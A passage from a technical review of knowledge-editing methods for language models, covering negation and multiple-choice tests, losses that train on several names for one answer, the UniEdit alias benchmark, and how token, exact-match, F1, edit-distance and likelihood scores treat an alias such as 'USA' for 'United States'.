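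The researchers tested nine editors that, like ROME and MEMIT, locate a fact in the model and then change it. Each editor made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, in batches of 100, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A result counted as a match only if the model's tokens equalled those of the target. With MEMIT on Llama 3, the model produced the CounterFact target after 98.2% of the normal prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. In the reverse test, they edited with "is not English" and tested with "is", and the model still produced the target in 81.5% of cases.

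Liu and colleagues conclude that editors rely on shortcuts from the subject to the target tokens and "collapse entirely" under negation on all four datasets. Their results vary more than this suggests. On WCF, a dataset of counterfactual edits drawn from Wikidata, Llama 3 produced the target after only 4% to 8% of the negated prompts, depending on the editor, compared with 65% to 78% of the normal ones. They also give no negation scores for the unedited models. If Llama 3 already completes "is not" with "French" before any edit, the edited fact behaves much like the fact it replaced.

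The negation test is inconclusive about aliases. It shows that the link from the subject to the answer can ignore the word "not", but not whether that link leads to the entity or to the string. In the running example, a model could mistakenly continue "X is not a citizen of" with "United States" whether it has linked X to the country or only to that spelling of its name.

Their other test comes closer, because the correct response doesn't consist of target tokens. The model reads a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" and has to judge whether it is true or false. Accuracy was usually far below the success rate on the normal prompts:

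| MEMIT edits | Target produced | Statement judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 98.2% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3, MQuAKE | 96.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 93.4% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, MQuAKE | 69.9% | 14.9% |

The gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because Liu and colleagues dropped the statements that the model judged true both before and after the edit, all of which would have counted as correct. Every remaining "true" is therefore an answer that changed after the edit. On CounterFact, MEMIT changed Llama 3's answer to "true" for almost two-thirds of the remaining statements, even though the training never included that word. This is hard to explain if the edit only makes the model output "English".

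A link to the target string could still affect the model's judgment indirectly. The statement contains the exact target, so the edit makes the sentence more likely as text, and the model may judge likely sentences to be true. Asking about "X is a citizen of the USA" would avoid repeating the target string. Asking about a false statement of the same form, such as "X is a citizen of Canada", would show whether the model had just become more likely to agree with any statement about X.

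### Choosing the target from a list

A multiple-choice test separates recognizing the new answer from producing it. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using only zsRE questions on which the model held firmly to its old answer. They then gave the model the old and new answers as options and had it reply with a letter. They call it "surface compliance" when the model writes the new answer without being given options but doesn't choose it from the list.

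| Editor | Writes the target | Chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit, a relative of MEMIT that limits interference with other facts, did equally well on both measures. RLEdit and UltraEdit, which compute their weight changes differently, made the model write the new answer far more often but hardly changed its choices. Their small gains over the unedited model may not be meaningful, because different question templates moved the unedited model's rate to around 40%, or to about 50% with an extra "uncertain" option. Gu and colleagues describe both editors as falling below the unedited model, although their rates in the table are slightly higher.

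These results suggest that RLEdit and UltraEdit taught the model to produce the answer after a certain kind of prompt, rather than giving it a new belief about the subject. Much of that learning didn't carry over to a prompt with options. If a model often fails to choose "United States" from a list, there is little reason to expect it to choose "USA" reliably. AlphaEdit's result is more encouraging, but the model could have chosen the correct option because it repeats the exact string used in the edit. Listing "USA" as the option instead, with the edit unchanged, would test the alias with almost no extra work.

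Putting the fact in the prompt worked better than any of the edits. When the prompt included a passage supporting the new answer, the unedited model chose that answer 88.5% of the time.

### Training on several names

If training on one name may suppress the others, an obvious remedy is to train on all of them. Let $a_1, \dots, a_K$ be the names, such as "United States", "USA" and "America". There are two natural ways to extend the loss:

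$$L_{\text{avg}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(a_k \mid x) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{sum}} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(a_k \mid x)$$

The average loss $L_{\text{avg}}$ asks for every name to be likely. The summed loss $L_{\text{sum}}$ only asks for the names to be likely in total, however the probability divides among them. The difference is large when one name dominates:

| United States | USA | America | $L_{\text{avg}}$ | $L_{\text{sum}}$ |
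|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 3.31 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.051 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.010 |

The summed loss is near its minimum for the model in the top row, even though that model will very rarely write "USA". The average loss is high for that model and lowest when the three names are equally likely.

The gradients explain how training would proceed. The gradient of the summed loss is a weighted version of the gradients for the separate names:

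$$\nabla L_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \nabla\big(-\log P(a_k \mid x)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{P(a_k \mid x)}{\sum_i P(a_i \mid x)}$$

A name that is already likely gets most of the training, so its advantage over the other names tends to grow. The average loss weights every name equally throughout training.

To compare this with the competition between first tokens, suppose there are two names, each a single token with a starting probability of 0.05. Training on one of them alone lowers the other's logit, with a derivative of +0.05. Under either of the new losses, the derivative is −0.45 for each name, so training raises both. The two losses differ once one name is ahead. At probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10, the average loss still strongly raises the less likely name, with a derivative of −0.40, and lowers the more likely one. The summed loss is already close to its minimum, so it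 barely raises the less likely name, with a derivative of −0.01. Unlike the usual loss, which lowers the other name's logit at every step, the summed loss never lowers the logit of a correct name.

Neither loss trains the model to use each name as often as people do. The average loss trains it to write "America" as often as "United States", even if people seldom finish this sentence with "America". An editor could replace the equal weights with shares $q_k$, based on how often the unedited model uses each name for someone it already treats as an American citizen. The loss $-\sum_k q_k \log P(a_k \mid x)$ is lowest when the model uses the names in those proportions, if the list includes every name it uses.

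ROME's usual stopping point, a loss of 0.05, would also have to change, because the average loss over three names that can't occur together can't fall below $\log 3$, or about 1.10. The summed loss needs the probability of each whole string, but ROME's published code averages over tokens. It also needs the end-of-string correction mentioned earlier if one name on the list begins with another.

There is little evidence on how well any of this would work. The editors tested in these three studies all train on one target string per edit. The closest thing to a loss that accounts for aliases is "Learn the Inference", which Zhang and colleagues add to ROME and MEMIT. It first gives the unedited model the new fact in the prompt, as in "Imagine that X is a citizen of the United States". During the search for the value vector, an added loss then keeps the edited model's predictions close to those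 the unedited model made with the fact in its prompt. This comparison covers every possible next token, so if the prompt makes "USA" more likely, the loss also favors making it somewhat more likely in the edited model. However, the usual loss on the target string remains, and the unedited model may simply copy "United States" from the prompt.

With this addition, ROME's average probability for the target on GPT-J's multi-hop questions fell from 41.03% to 11.12%, while the probability for the correct answer stayed at about 17%. Removing the part that compares next-token predictions gave results close to those of plain ROME. The researchers didn't measure any aliases.

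No one has tested varying the answer during training, but the closest method that has been tested is varying the question. This is called paraphrase augmentation. It was first used in editing by fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues tried it with MEMIT. They had GPT-4o write ten rewordings of each edited fact, then trained MEMIT on five reworded prompts with random text in front instead of its usual prompts. The edited model did better on reworded questions but worse on everything else, including the tests for overfitting. The researchers attribute this to every rewording ending in the same target, so that the model learned to produce that target however the sentence was worded. Adding five other facts about the subject did reduce overfitting, probably because the model then saw examples in which the subject's name led to a different answer.

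Training on several names would break the link between X and a single string, which paraphrase augmentation leaves in place. But every training example would still lead from X to the United States. If the overfitting comes from the link between X and the country, a model trained on three of the country's names might answer a question about X's profession with any of them.

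## Tests of whether an edited model gives another valid name

Benchmarks seldom test whether an edited model can give the new answer under another name. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that does. The paper compares eleven benchmarks on twelve features and lists only its own as covering object aliases. RippleEdits accepts several names for an answer when it scores outputs, but a model that always wrote "United States" would pass whether or not it could also write "USA".

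### How UniEdit tests an alias

UniEdit draws its facts from Wikidata, a public database that gives each entity a main label and often a list of aliases. Chen and colleagues cut Wikidata's 113.7 million entities to 29.9 million, mainly by dropping those without an English label. They then sampled facts from 25 domains and used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to turn them into sentences that end with the answer. The benchmark has 311,142 entries, each with one edit, one generality prompt and one locality prompt.

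In one entry, the edit sets the composer of *Die Weihnachtsgeschichte* to Hugo Distler. The generality prompt, "The composer of Die Weihnachtsgeschichte is", keeps the same subject *s* and relation *r*, but the expected answer is "August Hugo Distler", an alias of the object *o*\* instead of *o*\* itself.

The researchers applied seven editors to three models. Five of the editors have come up already. The others are T-Patcher, which adds neurons to the model's last layer, and GRACE, which stores replacement activations and uses them when a new input is close enough to a stored one. These are the overall generality scores:

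| Editor | GPT2-XL (1.5B) | GPT-J (6B) | Llama-3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.04 | 33.04 | 51.81 |
| Fine-tuning | 49.46 | 57.25 | 69.00 |
| ROME | 35.84 | 45.33 | 51.38 |
| AlphaEdit | 37.20 | 43.91 | 55.10 |
| T-Patcher | 45.40 | 48.16 | 49.83 |
| GRACE | 28.00 | 33.16 | 51.89 |
| SERAC | 78.79 | 81.32 | 83.66 |
| IKE (in-context editing) | 76.46 | 79.05 | 89.52 |

On Llama-3.1, ROME barely changed the score, although the edited model gave the new answer to the original prompt with 76% reliability. SERAC and IKE did far better, but both used the benchmark's own training data, which contains the same kinds of question as the test. The researchers trained SERAC on this data and filled IKE's prompts with as many random examples from it as would fit.

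Each of these figures combines results on object aliases with results on rewordings, reversed relations, renamed subjects, questions that need several steps, and yes-or-no questions about whether two descriptions fit the same entity. (The instructions for writing the yes-or-no questions specify that the answer is always "Yes".) An editor could therefore rank high overall and still do badly on aliases.

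Chen and colleagues use radar charts to show scores for each criterion separately. They report that most editors score lower when a prompt combines several difficulties, for example when a reworded prompt also involves aliases of the subject and object. IKE was an exception. It did better on prompts that combined an object alias with a reversed relation and an extra reasoning step than on prompts with only an object alias. The researchers attribute this to the random examples in IKE's prompt, which demonstrated the combination more often because it is more common in UniEdit than the simple alias test. If they are right, IKE's alias score depends partly on how many alias examples its prompt contains.

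Another possible reason is that the object-alias label doesn't always mean the model has to write an alias. One entry with this label names the painter Max Beckmann as the creator of a drawing. Its generality prompt calls him "Max Beckman" and expects the title of another of his works, which tests whether the model can read an alias. A reversed relation also moves the edit's new answer into the question, so the combination on which IKE did better may not require the model to write another name for that answer.

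### A place among the top five

For most generality prompts, Chen and colleagues check whether each token of the expected answer is among the model's five most likely predictions at that position. The model can pass without generating the alias or even giving it a higher probability than a wrong answer.

The invented edit from the previous section, in which only the logit of "United" rises, shows how lenient this is. Suppose only "Portugal" and "United" were as likely as "USA" before the edit. "USA" is then in the top three both before and after, so a top-five test would accept it both times, even though the edit made it a tenth as likely. The test would also accept "Portugal" if someone entered it as the expected answer.

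Checking each token separately makes some aliases even easier to get right. The description suggests that the model is given the earlier tokens of the expected answer at each step. After "August", the rest of the composer's full name is "Hugo Distler", which the edit trained directly, so only the start of the alias tests anything new. "USA" is a better test for "United States" because the two names begin with different words.

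The criterion can also be too strict. People seldom call the composer August Hugo Distler, and even a model that learned about him in its original training may not rank "August" among its top five predictions. If so, failing this prompt would reflect normal naming rather than a faulty edit. Distinguishing the two would require testing how the model names people in facts it learned before the edit, which UniEdit doesn't measure.

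### When the edit already contains the alias

The target in the Distler entry is "Hugo Distler (August Hugo Distler)", so the edit already includes the name that the test later expects. Seven of the 16 edits in Chen and colleagues' tables have another name for the answer in parentheses, such as "Nevada (NV, Nevada, United States)". These names probably come from the instruction given to DeepSeek-V3 for writing the edits, which includes the answer's label, description and aliases.

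The outputs of edited models show that these parentheses reached the training text. One edit places a planetary nebula in the constellation "Cepheus (Cep, Cephei)". Five of the seven editors made GPT2-XL reproduce that whole string, and after fine-tuning the model continued with "in the constellation Cep, Cephei (Cep". The target for the Beckmann drawing lists "Max Carl Friedrich Beckmann" among other names, and the model edited with T-Patcher repeated "Carl Friedrich" over and over.

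This doesn't settle how much the parentheses help on the alias test. In the Distler edit, the model learns to write "August" after an opening parenthesis, whereas the test checks for it directly after "is". But both positions follow the same work's title, and an edit that acts on the title could easily raise the probability of "August" in both. A good score on such an entry could therefore come from the training text, so we can't conclude from it that the edit carried over to a name that text didn't include.

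This would be easy to fix because Wikidata already separates an entity's label from its aliases. One could remove the aliases in parentheses, repeat the edits and score the same prompts. Any drop in the alias scores would show how much of the earlier success came from including the aliases.

### Renaming the subject is a different test

Subject aliases have received more attention in editing benchmarks. *RippleEdits* includes a test that *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates with the musician Prince. After an edit to who Prince's sibling is, the model should give the same new sibling for "Prince Roger Nelson". UniEdit has subject aliases too, as when an edit about geotechnical engineering leads to a question about "geotechnics". (Here again the edit already mentions the alias.)

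For the running example, the two tests look like this:

| Test | Prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject alias | "[X's nickname] is a citizen of" | United States |
| Object alias | "X is a citizen of" | USA |

Subject-alias and object-alias tests can fail for different reasons. ROME computes its key from one name of the subject, and a nickname may produce a key too different to retrieve the new value. The model then gives its old answer or no sensible answer, so accepting other names for the new answer doesn't help. In the object-alias test, the key is the same as in the edit, and the result depends on how the later layers turn the new value into words.

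Unedited models are already sensitive to the subject's name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedirectQA, a dataset built from Wikipedia's redirects, the pages that send a reader from "NYT" to "The New York Times". It covers 14,672 facts, with 15,888 pairs of questions that differ only in the subject's name. Pythia-12B, for instance, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

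All 13 models in the study answered correctly with one name and incorrectly with the other for some pairs of names. They were most consistent when the names differed only in spelling, punctuation or accents, and less so with aliases and abbreviations. Initialisms were especially hard. Sometimes a model did better with the less standard name. For example, Pythia got José García Castro's sport wrong under that name but right under "Pepillo II".

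These results give little evidence about which name a model uses for its answer. Nishida and colleagues kept the correct answer fixed and accepted any of its listed names, so "USA" and "United States" would have earned the same credit. A model may also understand "NYT" in a question but always write "The New York Times" in its answers. Since none of the models had been edited, the study can't show whether editing in a new fact affects all the names of its answer.

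One reason to keep the subject's name constant in an object-alias test is that, if both names changed, a failure could come from either the subject's new name or the object's alias.

### Evidence that comes near

A few other studies are relevant but do not test aliases directly. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that models gave the first token of an edited answer a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for facts they had learned in their original training. In an example with ROME, the new answer "Apple" had a probability of 0.992 after the prompt "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by".

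For an answer with a single common name, such as Apple, this only shows overconfidence. For the United States it would also crowd out the other names. With "United" at 0.99, the model would write the target at least 99 times as often as "USA". A model that normally wrote "USA" for one American in five would no longer do so for X, even if the edit had linked X to the country itself. (The 40% left over for known facts also includes wrong answers and words such as "the", so it isn't a measure of how often models use aliases.)

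One example in *CrispEdit* (2026), an edit with a misspelled target, shows the opposite behaviour. The question asked for the singer Marina Rebeka's voice type, and the target was "mezzo-srano". The model instead answered "mezzo-soprano" after an AlphaEdit edit and "mezzo soprano" after an UltraEdit edit. With a third editor it answered "mezzo-oprano", and with a fourth it produced the misspelled ending repeatedly.

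The corrected spellings suggest that the model's ordinary knowledge of words can override the exact target. But "soprano" is by far the most natural word after "mezzo" for any singer, so the model could have corrected the ending even if the edit linked Rebeka only to the first few letters of the voice type. A single case in which both spellings start the same way is also much weaker evidence than a switch from "United States" to "USA".

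Studies of editing across languages come closer to testing whether an edited model gives another valid name. If someone edits a model in French to answer "États-Unis" and then asks the question in English, the expected answer is "United States", a different string for the same country. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports such an experiment with Llama 3 8B. After edits in French and Spanish with a method called LangEdit, the success score rose from the unedited model's 31.03 to 59.02 on English questions, and from 30.92 to 57.37 on reworded English questions.

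So at least part of what the model learned in French and Spanish was available in English. It is unclear how much of this involved a new string, because many names of people and places are the same in all three languages. The language of the question also changes, which is a cue for which name to use. An English prompt that ends in "is a citizen of" contains no such cue for "USA".

*CLM-Bench* (2026) measures transfer between Chinese and English, where names usually have no characters in common. Accuracy on Chinese questions was about the same after mixed editing in both languages as after editing in Chinese alone, and the same held for English. Training on the other language's names as well therefore seems to have made little difference. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025), which also deals with edits across languages, defines success on each question by a single reference answer. A model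 that had learned the new fact in both languages would therefore fail if it wrote "USA" where the reference was "United States".

### A design for a one-name experiment

The experiment below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. It trains an edit on one name and measures the others, so any change in those must come from the model.

1. Choose answers with at least two common names that start with different tokens, where neither name contains the other. "United States" and "USA" qualify, but "Hugo Distler" and "August Hugo Distler" don't. Check that no alias occurs in the target or in the training prompts.
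2. Before the edit, record the probability of each name after "X is a citizen of". Do the same for the old answer and for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "Canada".
3. Edit the model with "United States" only, and record the same probabilities again.
4. Restore the original model, edit it with "USA" only, and repeat the measurements.
5. Record how the unedited model divides its probability between the names for people it already treats as American.
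6. Repeat the test with prompts that call for a particular form, such as an abbreviation or a full official name.

*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) notes that Wikidata's default form of a name isn't always the natural one. In Russian, for example, it lists Tolstoy with his surname first, which sounds bureaucratic. If an experiment takes its names straight from Wikidata, a model that avoids such unnatural forms could be wrongly counted as failing to transfer the edit. RedirectQA's categories would be useful for choosing names, since an edit may well carry over more easily to a new spelling than to an initialism.

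Two quantities summarize the measurements. If $P$ is the probability before the edit and $P'$ the probability after it, the transfer to "USA" is

$$T = \log\frac{P'(\text{USA})}{P'(\text{Canada})} - \log\frac{P(\text{USA})}{P(\text{Canada})}$$

Comparing "USA" with "Canada" removes two effects unrelated to the alias. An edit that makes "United" more likely makes all other first tokens less likely together, and an edit might also make every country name more likely after X. Neither effect would change the ratio between "USA" and "Canada". Canada could be unusual, so a real experiment would average over several countries.

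The other quantity is the alias's share of the two names:

$$S = \frac{P(\text{USA})}{P(\text{USA}) + P(\text{United States})}$$

The table shows the results of both tests on the edits from the previous section. It adds a value for "Canada" and assumes, for simplicity, that "States" always follows "United". The last row is for a person Y whom the unedited model already treats as American.

| Case | United States | USA | Canada | T | S |
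|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X before the edit | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | | 0.50 |
| X, only the target rises | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.006 |
| X, both names rise | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.0009 | 3.3 | 0.06 |
| Y, a fact already known | 0.60 | 0.15 | | | 0.20 |

If both names rise, "USA" becomes about 27 times as likely relative to "Canada", so the edit has clearly reached the alias. The alias's share is still only 0.06, compared with 0.20 for Y. The model has connected X with the country, but it uses the trained name more than it normally would. Both quantities are needed to show this. If only the target rises, *T* is zero and the edit has not reached the alias.

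Step 4 runs both edits on the same facts to show whether the result depends on which name the editor received. Models write "United States" so often that transfer from "USA" to "United States" could look strong, and transfer in the other direction weak, for that reason alone.

The baseline from known facts matters because unedited models use more than one name for the same thing. In *LLMpedia* (2026), language models wrote an encyclopedia from memory, and a filter removed proposed articles that duplicated existing ones. The most common duplicates included US government departments, under names that began with "U.S.", "US" or "United States". But counts of such duplicates aren't a reliable measure of aliases. In the GPT-5-mini run, the filter assigned 1,814 duplicates to the University of Oxford, which is surely more than the number of names the university has. Measuring the probabilities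 directly for a set of known Americans would avoid that problem.

The prompts in step 6 are needed because a model could fully represent the United States and still almost never write "USA" after "X is a citizen of". After "The abbreviation for the country of which X is a citizen is", the abbreviation is the right answer and the trained string is wrong. The experiment should include only prompts of this kind that the unedited model answers correctly for known Americans. It should also use them for a British person, for whom the answer is "UK", because otherwise an edit that made the model write "USA" after every such request would appear to succeed.

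A model that gives the correct abbreviation may have recalled the country, or it may have recalled the string "United States" and shortened it, as it could for any phrase whose initials it knows. The difference hardly matters to a user who needs "USA" in a form. Researchers could study it by adding the earlier prompt about the capital of X's country and checking whether success on that prompt correlates with transfer to the alias.

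## Scores that compare the model with a single reference answer

Most editing benchmarks store one string as the correct new answer and score the edited model against it. If the string is "United States", a model that answers "USA" can get full, half or no credit, depending on whether the score compares tokens, finished text or probabilities.

### Scoring token by token

The customary score is token accuracy under teacher forcing. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, a paper on fine-tuning edits that disturb other predictions less, define it as follows for a prompt $x$ and a reference answer $y$ of $m$ tokens:

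$$\text{Acc}(x, y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_t = y_t\right], \qquad \hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{v} P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the model's top-ranked token is the reference token and 0 otherwise. At every position, the model receives the earlier reference tokens as input, even if it would have generated different ones.

If the reference answer is "United States", split into two tokens, a model that would output "USA" gets the first token wrong. The scoring code then supplies "United", after which almost any model ranks "States" first, so the score is 0.5. A model that would output "United Kingdom" also scores 0.5, because it gets the first token right and the second wrong. The unedited model, which still outputs "Portugal", probably also ranks "States" first after "United" and so scores 0.5 too.

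More generally, a model that misses the first token of an $m$-token name but predicts the rest scores $(m-1)/m$, which is 0.75 for a four-token name. This unearned credit may partly explain why the unedited Llama 3 scored 26.0% on zsRE in Jeong and colleagues' experiments but only 0.9% on CounterFact. In their samples, 77% of the zsRE targets had more than one token, compared with 1.3% of the CounterFact targets. Some of the difference may also come from zsRE answers that the model already knew.

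Jeong and colleagues also report a stricter score that gives credit only if every token is right. An answer passes exactly when the model, generating without teacher forcing, would begin with the whole reference. If the model ranks the first reference token first, greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token, would produce it. The model would then see the same text that the scoring code supplies, and the same holds at each later position. Teacher forcing therefore inflates token accuracy only through partial credit. KLOD's edits to Llama 3 gained very little from partial credit on the multi-token zsRE targets, where token accuracy was 99.85% and the strict score was 99.61%.

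The other common token score uses free generation but stops the model early. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, which introduces an editor that stores edits in an external memory, let the model continue from its own tokens until it has written $L$ of them, the number in the reference:

$$\hat{t}_j = \arg\max_{v} P(v \mid x, \hat{t}_1, \dots, \hat{t}_{j-1}), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{t}_j = t_j\right]$$

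The answer "Portugal" now scores 0, as it should. But "USA" followed by a full stop also scores 0, while "United Kingdom" still scores 0.5, so the wrong country scores higher than the correct alias. Even "the United States" scores 0, because "the" shifts each reference token one position later.

The score also depends on which form of the answer the dataset stores as the reference. If the dataset had stored "USA", a single token, a model that answered "United States" would score 0 under both methods.

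### Comparing finished text

Exact match ignores how the model arrived at its answer and compares the finished text with the reference. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, use it on questions about the consequences of an edit. For a set $\mathcal{T}$ of questions $q$ with expected answers $\hat{o}$,

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{(q, \hat{o}) \in \mathcal{T}} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{ans}(q) = \hat{o}\right]$$

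Researchers usually normalize both strings first. Jeong and colleagues, for example, convert them to lower case, remove punctuation and articles, and reduce repeated spaces to one. After these steps, "The United States." matches "United States". "U.S.A." becomes "usa", which would match the reference "USA" but not "United States". Misspellings and different names still don't match.

Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It treats the answer and the reference as sets of words, $A$ and $R$, and combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference (precision) with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer (recall):

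$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the reference answer is "United States", the answer "United Kingdom" shares one of its two words, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. "USA" shares no words with the reference and scores 0. Because the formula compares sets of words, an answer that repeats "United States" ten times scores 1.

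The table gives these scores for six possible answers, assuming that the model ranks "States" first after "United" unless its own answer is "United Kingdom". Exact match and F1 in the table use the normalization described above.

| Model's answer | Teacher forcing | Free generation, two tokens | Exact match | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the United States | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
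| United States of America | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| USA | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Portugal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"USA" and "Portugal" have the same score in every column. None of these methods can distinguish a model that learned the new fact but used another name from one that the edit didn't change at all.

Partial credit can account for much of an F1 score. When Moteu Ngoli and colleagues used ROME on GPT-2 Medium and asked about the edited facts directly, F1 was 16.4% and exact match was 7.6% on one dataset. The difference could come from longer forms of the right name or from wrong names that share a word with it, and the two averages can't show which.

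### Allowing for small spelling differences

A score based on edit distance can accept a misspelled answer because it compares individual characters. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Banerjee, Halder and colleagues used it in *Breaking Boundaries* (2024), a study of ROME and MEMIT edits across eight languages. They counted an output as an "exact match" if it contained the reference anywhere, and as a "partial match" if it didn't but had a Levenshtein ratio above 80%.

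They define this ratio as the distance divided by the length of the longer text. Taken literally, this definition gives less similar strings a higher ratio, so the rule would accept the wrong answers. The table shows both this ratio and the similarity, which is 1 minus the ratio. Uppercase and lowercase letters count as different characters.

| Output | Reference | Distance | Ratio as defined | Similarity |
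|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | United States | 11 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Portugal | United States | 11 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Untied States | United States | 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Austria | Australia | 2 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| North Korea | South Korea | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The literal rule accepts "USA", but it also accepts "Portugal" and rejects the misspelling "Untied States". The researchers almost certainly applied the threshold to similarity instead, because the literal rule would accept nearly any wrong answer and push the scores towards 1, and many of their partial-match scores are close to 0.

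With the similarity threshold, the rule accepts the misspelling and rejects "USA". It also accepts "North Korea" for "South Korea", and it only narrowly rejects "Austria" for "Australia". Small changes to the formula can reverse such close decisions. Many string-matching programs use another ratio, twice the number of characters that the strings share in order, divided by their combined length. For "Austria" and "Australia" this gives 14/16, or 0.875, so the rule would accept the wrong country.

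In Banerjee and colleagues' results for ROME edits made and tested in German on one multilingual model, the looser rule raised reliability on CounterFact from 0.83 with exact match to 0.96 with partial match. Some of the additional answers it accepted may be harmless variants, such as a different word ending, but others may be similar names for different things. Partial match can also miss aliases, because edit distance measures how alike two strings look and aliases often look nothing alike.

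### Asking which answer is more likely

A likelihood test doesn't need the model to write anything. It compares the probability of the new answer $o^*$ with that of the old answer $o$, as Meng and colleagues did with CounterFact. With $P'$ for the edited model, the edit succeeds if

$$P'(o^* \mid x) > P'(o \mid x)$$

In the first section's invented example, the edited model gives "United States" a probability of 0.45 and "Portugal" 0.05, so the edit passes. It would also pass if the alias "USA" had 0.60, "United States" 0.10 and "Portugal" 0.05. The likelihood test is more lenient with aliases than the text scores are, but only because it ignores every answer except the two it compares. The edit would still pass if the wrong answer "United Kingdom" had the 0.60 instead. But it would fail if "USA" had 0.80, "United States" 0.03 and "Portugal" 0.05.

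Moteu Ngoli and colleagues define edit success with a different comparison. They require the new answer's probability in the edited model to exceed the old answer's probability in the unedited model:

$$P'(o^* \mid x) > P(o \mid x)$$

If the unedited model gave "Portugal" 0.60, the edit in the example now fails, because 0.45 is less than 0.60. Yet the edited model is nine times as likely to write "United States" as "Portugal". The comparison can also be too lenient. If the unedited model gave "Portugal" only 0.02, an edited model with "United States" at 0.03 would pass even if "Portugal" had somehow risen to 0.50. The test therefore depends on how confident the model was before the edit. (The results they report use exact match and F1.)

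Another complication arises when the two answers have different numbers of tokens. Because token probabilities multiply, longer names tend to have lower totals. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization*, a post by a research group that maintains a widely used testing program, describes this as a bias towards shorter answers. One remedy is to divide the total log-probability by the number of tokens $\ell$:

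$$\text{total} = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}), \qquad \text{per-token mean} = \frac{\text{total}}{\ell}$$

The choice can reverse the result. Suppose that "United" has a probability of 0.05, "States" has 0.95 after it, and "Portugal", a single token, has 0.06. The last column converts the mean back into a probability:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Total probability | Per-token average |
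|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.218 |
| Portugal | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

"Portugal" has the higher total probability, but "United States" has the higher per-token average. "States" is easy to predict after "United", which raises the average for a name that the model rarely starts to write. "United" would need a probability of only about 0.004 for the new answer to have the higher average.

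The total is better for judging an edit because it is the probability that the model's answer begins with that name. A model with these values would write "Portugal" more often than "United States", and greedy decoding would also favour "Portugal". Normalizing for length makes more sense in a multiple-choice test, where a correct option may be longer only because of its wording.

The choice between the two versions should seldom matter on CounterFact. Park and Jo found that 98% of its new answers are a single token for Llama 3, and the two versions agree whenever the old answer is also a single token. For datasets with longer names, a paper that reports a likelihood score needs to say which version its code uses.

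### How much the usual test overstates success

Edited models do much worse in ordinary question answering than token accuracy suggests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *The Mirage of Model Editing* with a new benchmark, QAEdit, which contains 19,249 questions from three existing datasets: TriviaQA, OpenAI's SimpleQA, and Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. Unlike CounterFact, QAEdit uses correct answers, and the researchers edited only questions that the model had answered incorrectly, so each edit was meant to correct a mistake. This left 12,715 questions for Llama-2-7b-chat. One edit gives "Horacio Coppola" as the answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" GPT-4 identified the subject of each question, which editing methods such as ROME need, and wrote a rephrased version of the question.

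They then scored the same edits in two ways, which differ in four respects:

| | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question used in the edit | An instruction to answer, then the question |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | The model's own earlier tokens |
| End of the answer | The length of the reference | A full stop, line break or end-of-text marker |
| Score | Share of matching tokens | An LLM judge's verdict |

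For single edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, average reliability was 96.8% in the usual test and 38.5% in the realistic one:

| Editor | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |

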